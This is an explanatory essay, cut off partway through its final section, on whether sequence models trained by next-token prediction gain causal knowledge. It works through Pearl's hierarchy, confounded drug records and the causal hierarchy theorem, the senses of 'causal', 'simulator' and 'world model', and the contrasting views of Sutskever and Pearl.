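# Next-token prediction and causal knowledge: what sequence models can and cannot be said to know

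## Predicting, intervening and asking what would have happened

An autoregressive sequence model predicts each item of a sequence from the items before it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. They work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They learn mainly by next-token prediction, in which training adjusts their parameters so that they give high probability to the token that came next. Other models of the same design work on medical records, robot movements or recorded driving.

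Researchers disagree about whether a model trained to predict the next token also acquires causal knowledge, meaning the ability to work out what an action would bring about, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what words mean. But some of the dispute has a mathematical answer, because statisticians and computer scientists have worked out what any learner can get from a given kind of data.

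### What a perfect predictor delivers

Any probability distribution over sequences splits into a product of next-item probabilities. This is the chain rule:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". A model that has every factor on the right therefore has the whole distribution and can generate new sequences from it. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes generation as repeated sampling from the probabilities the model has learned. The model draws one item, adds it to the context and draws again, whereas in training the context comes from the corpus. The chain rule holds for any ordering of the items. We can predict recovery from the drug or the drug from recovery, and both factorings describe the data equally well, so the order in which a model reads the items is not evidence of which causes which.

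Training scores each prediction by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came. With logarithms to base 2, a token that the model thought had a one-in-two chance costs 1 bit and a one-in-four token costs 2 bits. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, give the standard breakdown of the average loss over whole sequences:

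average loss = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M)

H(D) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove. KL(D ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution M is from the data's distribution D, and is zero only when the two are identical. The model with the best possible score is therefore the one that reproduces the distribution of its training data, including the conditional probability of each continuation given what came before. *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) states this consequence explicitly. Mazor and colleagues also proved that anyone with a predictor within δ bits of the optimum can turn it into a compressor for the same data that is within δ + 2 bits of the optimum.

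This ideal needs two qualifications. The loss does not constrain predictions in contexts that never occur in the training distribution, so two perfect predictors may answer differently there. Companies also usually train chat models further, on human feedback or other rewards, which moves their output away from the distribution of the original text.

### Three kinds of query

An observational query is about which things tend to occur together, such as what proportion of patients who took a drug recovered. A conditional probability, written P(Y | X), answers this kind of query. An interventional query is about what would happen if someone set X from outside, such as what proportion of patients would recover if every patient got the drug. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y | do(X)) to distinguish this from observation. A counterfactual query is about how a particular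 case would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

Pearl arranged these three tasks as the rungs of a ladder. His example of intervening in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is a seller who wonders what will happen if the price doubles. The seller cannot tell from past sales data alone, because customers may not react to a new pricing policy as they did when prices were high for other reasons.

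Defining the three queries exactly requires a description of how the data arise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses the structural causal model, which has four parts: background variables U that the model leaves unexplained, observed variables V, an equation for each observed variable that gives its value from its causes and U, and a probability distribution over U. Each kind of query corresponds to a different operation on this model.

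- For an observational query, draw U at random, solve the equations and count how often each result appears.
- For an interventional query, first delete the equation for X and write X = x in its place, leaving every other equation alone. This replacement is the do-operator.
- For a counterfactual query, use what happened to narrow down U for the case at hand, then replace the equation for X, then solve again with the same U. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses the usual names for these steps, which are abduction, action and prediction.

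Someone who can answer every counterfactual query can also work out the answers to interventional queries, and from those the answers to observational ones, because observing is the same as intervening on nothing. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this move from counterfactuals down to observations as a kind of projection. The difficulty is in moving the other way, from observations to interventions and from interventions to counterfactuals.

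The most familiar obstacle to moving from prediction to intervention is the confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate beyond any effect of one on the other. Countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives two structural causal models that both approximate these figures reasonably well. In one, chocolate consumption produces laureates, and in the other, national wealth drives both. Either model can be used to predict a country's laureates from its chocolate consumption, but a minister considering a chocolate subsidy to produce more laureates needs to know which is true.

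### Two drugs with the same records

A worked example shows how far apart seeing and doing can be. Suppose half of all patients with some disease have a severe form. Doctors give a drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Among severe patients 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it; among mild patients the figures are 90% and 80%. Out of 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Given the drug | Of these, recover | Not given the drug | Of these, recover |
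|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| 500 mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The drug helps both groups, but suppose the hospital's records list only the treatment and the outcome. They show 58% recovery with the drug and 70% without it, and a sequence model that learned them perfectly would give the same figures. These are correct predictions for patients at this hospital, where the recovery rate is lower with the drug because most treated patients are severe cases. But a doctor who used the figures to choose treatments would withhold a drug that helps both groups.

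We can answer the interventional query by keeping the same patients and replacing the doctors' rule. If everyone gets the drug, half of the 500 severe patients and 90% of the 500 mild ones recover, for a total of 700, or 70%. If no one gets it, 150 severe and 400 mild patients recover, or 55%. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between giving an intervention and not giving it. Here it is a gain of 15 percentage points, although the records suggested a loss of 12.

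Next-token training penalizes the interventional answer here. A model that forecasts 58% for treated patients has an average loss of 0.98 bits per outcome. If it forecast 70%, the correct answer to "what if we treat everyone?", its average loss would be 1.03 bits. The loss measures only the accuracy of forecasts under the doctors' existing rule, so this is not a defect of the training.

Even a cleverer learner could not recover the 15 points from the same records, because a hospital where the drug is harmful could have records with the same proportions. Suppose the disease has only one form, doctors decide whom to treat by tossing a coin, and 58% of patients recover with the drug and 70% without it. The records would then show the same four proportions as before: 29% treated and recovered, 21% treated and not recovered, 35% untreated and recovered, and 15% untreated and not recovered. A million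 more records from either hospital would only make the estimates of these proportions more precise, so they would not help a learner tell whether the drug is helpful or harmful.

The records do rule out some possibilities. If everyone had taken the drug, the 290 treated patients who recovered would still have recovered, along with anywhere from none to all of the 500 untreated patients, for a total between 290 and 790. By the same reasoning, between 350 and 850 would have recovered if no one had taken it. The drug's effect on the recovery rate is therefore between −56 and +44 percentage points. For a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so records of those two variables alone can never rule out that the drug has no effect.

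Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if no one did. The doctors had used a symptom to pick out the patients the drug suits. Hidden severity and selective prescribing are also common in hospital data. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) is about a formal limit on separating a patient's physiology from the process of care in electronic health records.

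### What experiments leave open

A randomised trial would show that the drug is harmful. But experiments answer interventional queries, and even perfect knowledge of every experiment may not be enough to answer counterfactual ones.

Let X and U be independent fair coin flips, where X = 1 means that a patient gets a treatment and U is some hidden feature of the patient. Let Y = 1 mean recovery. In the first world, Y = U, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, Y = X xor U, which equals 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1, so half of the patients (U = 0) recover only if treated and the other half (U = 1) recover only if untreated.

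In both worlds, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover. Half also recover if we set X to 1 for everyone, or to 0 for everyone, so a trial of any size would correctly find no average effect. But the worlds differ in what would have happened without treatment to a patient who was treated and did not recover. In the first world, U must be 0, and she would not have recovered untreated either. In the second, X = 1 and Y = 0 imply U = 1, so she would have recovered without the treatment. The treatment was therefore to blame only in the second world, and no trial of it can tell the two worlds apart.

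Bareinboim and colleagues give a version of this pair, adapted from Pearl. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) builds systems out of many such pairs and proves that a system of m pairs has 2^m different sets of counterfactual answers, all compatible with complete knowledge of what happens when an experimenter fixes any set of variables at any values.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these examples are typical, in a result they named the causal hierarchy theorem. For a given true model of a system, a higher layer of queries collapses to a lower one if every structural causal model that gives the same answers as the true model to all lower-layer queries also gives the same answers to all higher-layer queries. They showed that the true models for which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. If a true model is drawn at random from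 any smooth distribution over models, the probability that a collapse occurs is therefore zero.

The conditions matter for how much the theorem can carry:

- The system has finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and causation does not run in circles.
- The lower-layer answers are exact, as if from unlimited data, so the gap has nothing to do with sample size.
- The rival models include every structural causal model over the same observed variables. Nothing rules any of them out beforehand.
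- The conclusion is that some higher-layer query stays open. Particular queries may still have an answer.

"Almost never" also obscures a difference between the two gaps, because the gap from observation to intervention has no exceptions. One construction in the proof takes any model whose variables depend on one another and builds another that fits the same observations, but in which a single hidden variable sets all the others. Applied to the drug records, it gives a third hospital where 29% of patients are of a hidden type that is treated and recovers, 21% are of a type that is treated and does not recover, and so on. The drug has no effect there, and the recovery rate is 64% whether or not patients are treated. The same records therefore fit a gain of 15 points, a loss of 12 and no effect.

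In exceptional cases, observation and experiment together settle every counterfactual. This happens, for example, when X is a fair coin and Y copies X. Such exact copying has probability zero under a smooth distribution, but it still occurs in practice, because engineers routinely build devices that copy their inputs.

Larger or more flexible models do not get around the theorem. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) defined structural causal models whose equations are neural networks. They proved that for any true model with discrete variables, some network of this kind reproduces all its observational, interventional and counterfactual answers. They also proved that matching the observational data almost never determines a network's interventional answers, so a network can fit those data and still get interventions wrong. Pearl had already gone further, concluding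 that deep-learning systems that use only observational data and have no causal model will never answer questions about interventions.

Observational data can leave out a lot about the effects of interventions. Emadi considers variables that are all 0 half of the time and all 1 the other half. Such data arise whenever one variable is a coin toss and every other variable copies a neighbour, so that the copying forms a tree. With n variables there are nⁿ⁻¹ possible trees, or a billion for ten variables, and they all produce the same observations. But forcing one variable to 0 changes only the variables that copy it, directly or through others, so each tree gives a different set of answers about interventions. These are worst cases by design, so they don't show how much is usually missing.

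### What closes the gap

The theorem shows that causal inference requires more than observational data, and that experiments or assumptions can supply what is missing. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible.

An experiment supplies the missing kind of data. Randomisation physically carries out the do-operator: a coin toss replaces the doctors' rule, so severity no longer affects who gets the drug. A large trial at the first hospital would show 70% recovery with the drug and 55% without it. At the second hospital, it would show 58% with the drug and 70% without it. One of Emadi's families of models has two layers of five variables, with an unknown pattern of links between the layers. A learner that has only observations from such a model has at most one chance in 33 million of getting all the single-variable interventions right,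 however large its sample. Five well-chosen experimental settings are enough to get them all right, provided each is repeated often enough to show its full distribution.

The alternative is to know the causal graph. A causal graph has an arrow from A to B whenever A appears in the equation for B, and a two-headed arrow between variables that share a hidden influence. It leaves out what the equations look like. For the first hospital the graph has arrows from severity to drug, from severity to recovery and from drug to recovery. If severity is also in the records, an analyst can then compute the interventional answer without any experiment, by the back-door adjustment:

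P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) · P(z)

In words, the formula averages the recovery rates of the severity groups z, weighting each group by its share of all patients. For the drug, this gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%, as before. In this example, seeing differs from doing only in the weights. An ordinary conditional probability weights the same rates by each group's share of treated patients, which gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

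The formula is valid when the adjustment variables meet the back-door criterion, which requires that X not affect any of them and that they block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. The formula also requires both treated and untreated patients in every group. If the doctors had treated all severe cases, the records would contain no recovery rate for untreated severe patients.

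Whether the criterion holds depends on the graph and cannot be determined from the table. Suppose the column marked "severe" records a complication that patients develop after the treatment decision, and that the drug raises its rate from 20% to 80%. Suppose too that doctors had assigned the drug by coin toss. Every number in the table stays the same. But the drug now does some of its harm through the complication, so adjusting for it is a mistake, and the raw rates, 58% with the drug and 70% without, are the correct answers. We still need to know where the added column came from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a sequence model used to choose actions. Predicting requires only conditional probabilities, while evaluating an intervention requires the causal structure.

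When a hidden common cause remains, the graph is sometimes still enough to recover the effect. If the drug works entirely through a measured intermediate that the hidden cause does not directly affect, the front-door adjustment recovers it. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for exchanging or removing do-operators, covers the general case. Bareinboim and colleagues report that it is complete, meaning that if the graph and the data determine an effect, some sequence of the rules will derive it. Often the graph and the data do not determine the effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same graph and identical observations in which setting X = 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 62.5% in one model and 25% in the other.

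Emadi quantifies how much several of these assumptions help. When the background variables are independent and every combination of values has some chance of occurring, knowing the graph reduces the missing interventional information to a constant, whatever the size of the system. A common substitute for knowing the graph is faithfulness, the assumption that every statistical independence in the data reflects the graph rather than coincidence. Faithfulness helps less, and can leave about n log n bits undetermined in a system of n variables. With hidden common causes, the missing information can keep growing with the size of the system even when the graph is known.

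Counterfactuals require still more, since the two coin worlds agree on every such experiment. Knowing the equations would be enough, and so would certain unusual measurements. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), building on work by Raghavan and Bareinboim, treats cases in which an experimenter can manipulate the channel through which one variable receives information about another, and can thus physically draw samples from some counterfactual distributions. This is an exception to the older view that no experiment can sample from such distributions, but it applies only where there is such a channel to manipulate.

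All of these remedies add information that a table of treatments and outcomes lacks. A text corpus, however, may already contain such information, such as the report of the trial or a sentence stating that severe patients got the drug more often. Zečević and colleagues ask how the theorem applies when the causal assumptions it requires are written in the training data.

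## What is claimed when a model is called causal, a simulator or a world model

Developers call most large language models "causal language models", but the name is unrelated to whether a model can learn causes and effects from text. "Simulator" and "world model" can each mean either a model that predicts its data well or one that could work out the results of actions nobody took. People who argue about what models can learn from prediction often use the same word for different claims.

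### Three meanings of "causal"

A causal language model is an autoregressive one, in which no prediction depends on later tokens. Engineers likewise call any system causal if its output depends only on present and past inputs. *WaveNet* (2016), a model that generates audio, has "causal convolutions" in this sense. *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (2019) uses "causal language modeling" for predicting a word from the previous words. The alternative in that paper is masked language modeling, in which a model fills in words missing from random places and can use the text on both sides. Hugging Face's *Causal language modeling*, a guide to a software library for language models, also defines the term by which tokens the model can use.

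The restriction is needed mainly because training processes a whole passage at once. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each position in a text draws information from other positions, with weights that the network computes. Without the restriction, the network could use the fifth token itself to predict the fifth token. Hugging Face's *Glossary* describes a mask inside the model that hides the future tokens. The mask sets the weight on every later position to zero.

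"Future" here means further along in the text, as Raschka points out in *Causal attention*. It does not mean later in time. In "the bridge collapsed because a bolt had sheared", the effect comes before the cause, so a causal language model has to predict the collapse before it reaches the bolt. A model trained on the same sentences with their words in reverse order would be causal in the same sense.

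The second meaning concerns how a model produces its own text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a structural causal model. At each step, the network turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, and a sampler uses these probabilities and random noise to pick one. In the paper's example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue because it is the colour of the sea. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and letting the model continue is an intervention, but the new continuation may differ just because the sampler draws new noise. Finding out what the model would have written if it had picked purple is a counterfactual, which requires reusing the original noise. The model might then write that purple is the colour of lavender.

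Ordinary language models keep no record of this noise. Chatzi and colleagues conclude that the models' design prevents them from reasoning about alternatives to their own past output. A chatbot will still answer if a user asks what it would have said, but only by writing new text.

Even complete knowledge of the network does not settle these counterfactuals, because the network supplies only the probabilities. Suppose it gives blue 40%, green 30% and purple 30%, and the sampler picks green. With different text earlier on, the probabilities would have been 10%, 50% and 40%. These two sets of probabilities do not determine whether the sampler would still have picked green.

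- Chatzi and colleagues use a Gumbel-max sampler, which adds separate noise U_t (from a distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel) to the log-probability of each token t, and picks the token with the highest total. Green's probability rises by a larger factor than any other, so green certainly wins again.
- Another common sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one on which a random number falls. In the order blue, green, purple, green first covers 0.4 to 0.7 and then 0.1 to 0.6. A number between 0.6 and 0.7 would now pick purple, so green survives with probability two-thirds.
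- Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for treating each draw as truly random. Then nothing carries over from the first run, and green has its new probability of 50%.

All three produce the same text statistics. They differ only in what would have happened in a particular case, just as the two coin-flip worlds did when every experiment came out the same in both.

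The choice between them depends on the purpose. To see what an edit to a network changes and what it leaves alone, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, worked out which noise could have produced a given sentence and reran the edited network with it. Edits meant to be narrow had side effects, such as when changing how a network represents gender also altered unrelated continuations. Keeping the noise helps because it removes differences that have nothing to do with the edit, but it also makes the new text more like the old. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the probability of the token that actually appeared. Beckers considers this a drawback for anyone looking for small changes to a prompt that would have led to a very different answer.

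These are all causal claims about a text generator, which is an unusually easy case. Given the text so far, the probability of each continuation after a token is the same whether the model wrote the token or a user typed it, because nothing hidden affects both the token and what follows. Beckers shows that for changes to the prompt, the quantities at all three layers of Pearl's hierarchy have the same values, although they still correspond to different questions.

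None of this carries over to the world the text describes. Suppose a model has learned the hospital records in which 58% of treated patients recover. If someone types "drug given" into a new record, the model will continue with "recovered" 58% of the time, which correctly describes the effect of the typing on the text. But if every patient were given the drug, 70% would recover. Causal knowledge of the world, the third meaning, is whatever would allow a model to give the 70% figure. Ravfogel and colleagues complain that the literature on language models uses causal terms "casually and at times imprecisely", and treating the effect of a typed word as the effect of a drug would be a serious example.

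### Simulating text and simulating the world

In 2022 the idea that a language model is best described as a simulator spread among people working on AI safety. They had mostly thought about agents, which pursue goals, and oracles, which aim to give true answers. Neither fits a model trained only to predict text. The same model can write a villain's speech and his opponent's reply, so it makes little sense to attribute either character's goals to the model. If people usually answer a question wrongly, training rewards the model for predicting that wrong answer.

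On the simulator view, the network is like a law of physics, and the characters in the text it generates are like things that obey it. The state of the simulation is the text so far, and each time step adds one token. As training goes on, samples from the model become harder to distinguish from the training text.

The question of whether a language model can tell correlation from causation may therefore be about the network or about a character the network produces. A model that can write as a careful epidemiologist or as a careless journalist will answer the same question well or badly depending on the prompt, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence that the network lacks the knowledge.

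Proponents and critics soon disagreed about what the model was supposed to simulate. The critics took "simulator" to mean something that reproduces the process behind the text step by step, and objected that no existing model could do this. Reproducing the events that led to the text on the internet would take far more computation than any network has. Text also often appears in a different order from the one in which it was produced. For example, a hash function turns a piece of text into a short code, from which it is practically impossible to recover the text. Suppose someone calculates the code for a text and puts it before the text on a web page. A model that predicts the page from left to right has to predict the code first, so it cannot be retracing that person's steps.

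Defenders replied that their claim was only about the text: the network supplies a rule for extending it, and how the network computes that rule is a separate matter. Critics answered that this claim is so weak that it fits nearly any system that works in steps. It still has some use for predicting what a model will write before it is trained further as a chatbot. One can ask who or what probably wrote the text so far, and what the same source would write next. This works as a first approximation but fails where the task is beyond the model, such as factoring a very large number. The people who first proposed the simulator view have since called it mostly obvious but still endorse it. They think that readers who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood.

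The claim about text is well supported, because it comes close to restating the training objective. But it doesn't imply causal knowledge of the world, since a perfect simulator of the hospital's records would still produce the 58%. A simulator of the patients and their doctors would be much more useful. It would have to represent severity in some form, and someone could then change the doctors' rule and run it again. Showing that a network simulates the patients and doctors requires evidence about its internals, because both kinds of simulator could produce the same text.

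### Three things a world model might do

"World model" covers an even wider range. At the hospital where the drug helps, a model could do any of three things:

- **Track a state.** From a patient's notes, it works out that she has the severe form of the disease.
- **Predict transitions.** It gives her a 46% chance of recovery. This is the rate among all severe patients at a hospital where doctors treat 80% of them.
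- **Predict the effects of actions.** It gives her a 50% chance of recovery with the drug and 30% without it.

The second ability mixes the third with the habits of whoever is acting. If s is the present state, s′ the next one and a an action, then

P(s′ | s) = Σ_a P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, do(a))

as long as s includes everything that influences both the action and the result. For the severe patients this is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%. If the doctors change their habits, the 46% is out of date, while the 50% and the 30% still hold.

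Definitions often don't specify which ability they mean. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes learning a world model as learning to predict an environment's future state, "perhaps given certain actions". Including the action as an input helps but is not always enough. A model given the treatment but not the severity will still predict 58% recovery for treated patients.

The best-known claim of this kind comes from OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which introduced Sora, a model that turns written descriptions into video clips of up to a minute. Sora is a diffusion model, so it generates a clip from a grid of random patches instead of predicting one item after another. It learns to do this by predicting clean patches of video from noisy ones. Like a language model, it is trained only to match recorded data. OpenAI concluded that scaling up such models is "a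 promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". On its product page, *Sora*, the company said it was teaching AI to "understand and simulate" that world.

OpenAI reported that people and objects in Sora's clips move consistently through three-dimensional space as the camera turns. Objects often persist while hidden from view. A painter's strokes stay on the canvas, and a man who eats a burger can leave bite marks. Nobody had built in rules about objects or space, so Sora must have picked up these regularities from video. They are imperfect evidence that Sora tracks a state and predicts transitions. OpenAI acknowledged that Sora models breaking glass wrongly, does not always change food when someone eats it, and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* points out that in a demonstration of two pirate ships fighting in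 a cup, the cup's rim moves out of the frame and then rises out of the waves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator* took OpenAI to be saying that further scaling could solve such problems, but what OpenAI showed was that the clips look much better with more training.

There is less evidence about actions. The closest case is the video game Minecraft, where Sora can control the player while rendering the world. Because Sora also generates the player's moves, a clip shows what players tend to do together with what tends to follow, and in recorded play a move need not cause what follows it. To test the third ability, someone outside the model would choose a move, including one that players rarely make, and compare the result with the real game. OpenAI's evaluation was qualitative and included no such test.

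Sora can also extend a clip backwards. OpenAI showed three videos with different beginnings that all lead to the same ending. This is natural for a model of which frames go together, whereas a game's physics engine calculates each moment from the one before. The newsletter TheSequence's *The Sora Moment* (2026), which treats OpenAI's report as a turning point, nevertheless calls video generation models "the new physics engines". That is a stronger claim than OpenAI's, which was about where further scaling might lead. A physics engine can calculate the result of any push a player makes, and neither realistic clips nor the title of OpenAI's report shows that a video model can do the same.

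### The case that prediction requires understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that a model trained to predict what people write could match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

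Sutskever's argument is based on compression. A good predictor has to capture the statistics of its data in a compact form, and he argued that this requires understanding what it is about the world that produces them. Much of the data comes from people, whose behaviour comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to work these out as well. It could then combine them in new ways and guess what a person far more capable than anyone alive would do. He thought this would work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

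The link between prediction and compression has been a textbook result of information theory since Claude Shannon's work. Whether compression reveals causes depends on the data. Suppose 100 hospitals use the drug that helps both severe and mild patients. They differ in how many severe patients they see and in how often their doctors treat each form of the disease, but the four recovery rates are the same everywhere. If the records list severity, treatment and outcome, describing each hospital separately takes seven numbers, or 700 in total. A model that stores the four recovery rates once, plus three numbers per hospital for its mix of patients and its doctors' habits, needs 304. The shorter description separates the drug's results from the doctors' habits, which is most of what someone needs to predict the effect of changing those habits.

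Now suppose the records leave out severity. Each hospital's table then takes only three numbers, for a total of 300, while the description that includes severity still takes 304, so including severity no longer gives better compression. Sutskever's argument is therefore strongest where the data are varied and record the circumstances in which people acted. Text sometimes records these circumstances, unlike bare tables of treatments and outcomes.

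A related argument for the simulator view is that the most a model can learn from a large collection of recorded histories is the rule behind all of them, which would also cover situations that never occurred. Physicists similarly inferred general laws from the particular events they observed. Proponents acknowledged that text leaves out much of what led people to write it, and that several rules may predict the training data equally well but give different predictions for new cases. The causal hierarchy theorem makes this second difficulty precise for observational data. Other researchers reject the argument and hold that prediction yields only associations. Some have tested whether trained networks contain models of the processes behind their data.

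By 2025 Sutskever was putting more weight on what models lack. When he spoke to Patel again, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described the text used for next-token training as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In his view, a teenager who has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data knows much less but knows it more deeply. His example of a model's failure was a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another, and fixes the second by bringing back the first. He was not sure why this happens, but suggested as one possible reason that companies design the later stages of training around the tests they want their models to pass. If so, next-token prediction would not be the only cause.

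These remarks are compatible with the 2023 argument, which was about a predictor that is good enough, but they make it harder to infer understanding from an actual model's success. A model can have a low average loss and still predict badly in the unusual cases where knowing the cause matters most, because those cases contribute little to the average.

The table sets out what each description literally asserts and what would support it.

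| Description | What it literally asserts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal language model | Each prediction uses only earlier tokens | The design of the network; changing a later token leaves earlier predictions as they were |
| Causal model of text generation | Earlier text and random noise produce later text | Editing the text or the network and generating again; for counterfactuals, also a specified sampler |
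| Causal knowledge of the world | The model can work out what an action would bring about | Correct answers about experiments whose results are not in the training data, especially where correlation would mislead |
| Simulator of text | Repeated sampling produces text with the statistics of the training text | Low loss on new text; samples that are hard to tell from real ones |
| Simulator of what the text is about | The network reproduces the process behind the text | Internal steps that match stages of the process, and predictions that change correctly when a researcher alters those steps |
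| World model that tracks a state | The network represents how things currently stand | Researchers can read the state from the network, and changing it changes the predictions to match |
| World model that predicts transitions | The model gives the right probabilities for what comes next under the usual behaviour | Accurate forecasts in new cases where people act as they did in the data |
| World model that predicts the effects of actions | The model gives the right result for an action chosen from outside | Accurate forecasts when someone else chooses the actions, including unusual ones |
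| Video models as a path to world simulators (OpenAI) | Further scaling of video models would lead to general-purpose simulators | Physical errors that shrink with scale, and correct results for actions chosen from outside |
| Prediction as understanding (Sutskever) | Good enough prediction requires understanding what produced the data | Better prediction bringing correct answers in cases where the causes stay the same but the correlations change |

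## The view that prediction yields only associations

Pearl has long argued that a system which learns only by fitting observations stays at association, the lowest rung of his ladder of causation, however well it predicts. Sutskever, by contrast, thinks that a good enough predictor must have learned what produced its data. Pearl's view was fairly easy to defend while neural networks mostly labelled pictures or fitted tables of numbers. Once language models began to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals, often correctly, anyone who held that view had to explain how the models did so.

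### Pearl's argument

Pearl set out the argument in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. It has five steps:

1. Machine-learning systems improve by adjusting their parameters to fit a stream of inputs.
2. That stream contains only statistical information, about which things occur together and how often.
3. Answering a question on one rung of the ladder takes information from that rung or a higher one.
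4. Changing the training objective makes no difference. Some researchers had objected that deep learning is more than curve-fitting, because it tries to avoid fitting the accidents of a sample. Pearl replied that a system which optimises any property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, is still on the first rung.
5. Such a system therefore cannot answer questions about interventions it has not met before, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" It needs a causal model as well as data.

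The causal hierarchy theorem later made the third step precise. The fourth step covers next-token prediction because log-loss is computed from the observed data. The whole argument is sound for a model that sees only a hospital's records of treatments and outcomes.

Pearl saw a use for prediction. Once a causal graph has supplied a formula such as the back-door adjustment, someone still has to estimate its probabilities from a limited sample, and he thought deep learning excelled at that. But he did not expect it to produce science. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who held that Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky more accurately than their Greek rivals. The Greeks had wild pictures of how the heavens worked, with tubes of fire and an earth riding on turtles. Pearl thought this habit of modelling led Eratosthenes to measure the radius of the earth, an idea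 that would never have occurred to a Babylonian. The comparison assumes that a predictor can be accurate without a model of what it predicts, which Sutskever denies.

### What Pearl has said about language models

Pearl early on called large models "castles in the air", a social media remark that Zečević and colleagues quote. By September 2023 he had changed part of his view. When the science writer Mackenzie asked him about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Pearl said he had had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information.

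Pearl tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*, his book with Mackenzie. A captain signals two soldiers, both fire, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. ChatGPT first warned that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the second soldier's shot would still have killed him, and correctly identified this as a case of overdetermination. Pearl gave the answer an A+, but in causaLens' *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI* he called this kind of response a "cookbook answer" taken from philosophy papers.

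Pearl told Mackenzie that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text", but he told the podcaster Peterman, in *Turing Award Winner*, that language models do not violate the ladder's restriction. The two statements are compatible. Answers on a higher rung still require information from that rung, so the third step of his argument holds. He has given up the second step for language models because their training data contain more than first-rung information.

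He still has doubts about what the models do with it. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own to fit new knowledge into, and that someone who had guided it to the right answer on the firing squad problem would have to start from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure. In January 2026, on the Making Sense podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, he said that the models summarise world models written by people instead of discovering them from data. They are trained on what doctors have concluded from hospital records, for instance, and not on the records themselves. He said that more data and computing power would not overcome this limitation.

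Pearl also told Peterman that nobody knows how language models do this summarising. If so, it is hard to be confident that they do it without building something like a causal model. His evidence about ChatGPT was its behaviour in conversation. It needed careful prompting, which shows that it was unreliable but is weaker evidence about what it lacked internally.

### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues showed formally how a model could give correct causal answers while learning only associations. Their main example is that altitude affects temperature. A person can learn this from measurements taken in many places, and a statistician who assumes linear effects and noise that does not follow a bell curve can even recover the direction of causation from them. A person can also read on Wikipedia that it gets colder as you go up, and so learn the conclusion without the measurements. A language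 model's training text contains many such sentences.

They formalize their argument with meta structural causal models. A structural causal model M₂ is meta with respect to another, M₁, if the observational distribution of M₂ contains answers to interventional queries about M₁.

They illustrate it with chocolate and Nobel prizes. In M₁, wealth, a taste for chocolate and a talent for science are three independent coin flips. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it has both the wealth and the taste, and wins many prizes if it has both the wealth and the talent. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do. M₂ has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph of M₁. That graph has no arrow from chocolate to prizes, so if every country had to eat a lot of chocolate, the share winning many prizes would stay at a quarter. Someone can therefore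 answer an interventional query about M₁ by observing M₂.

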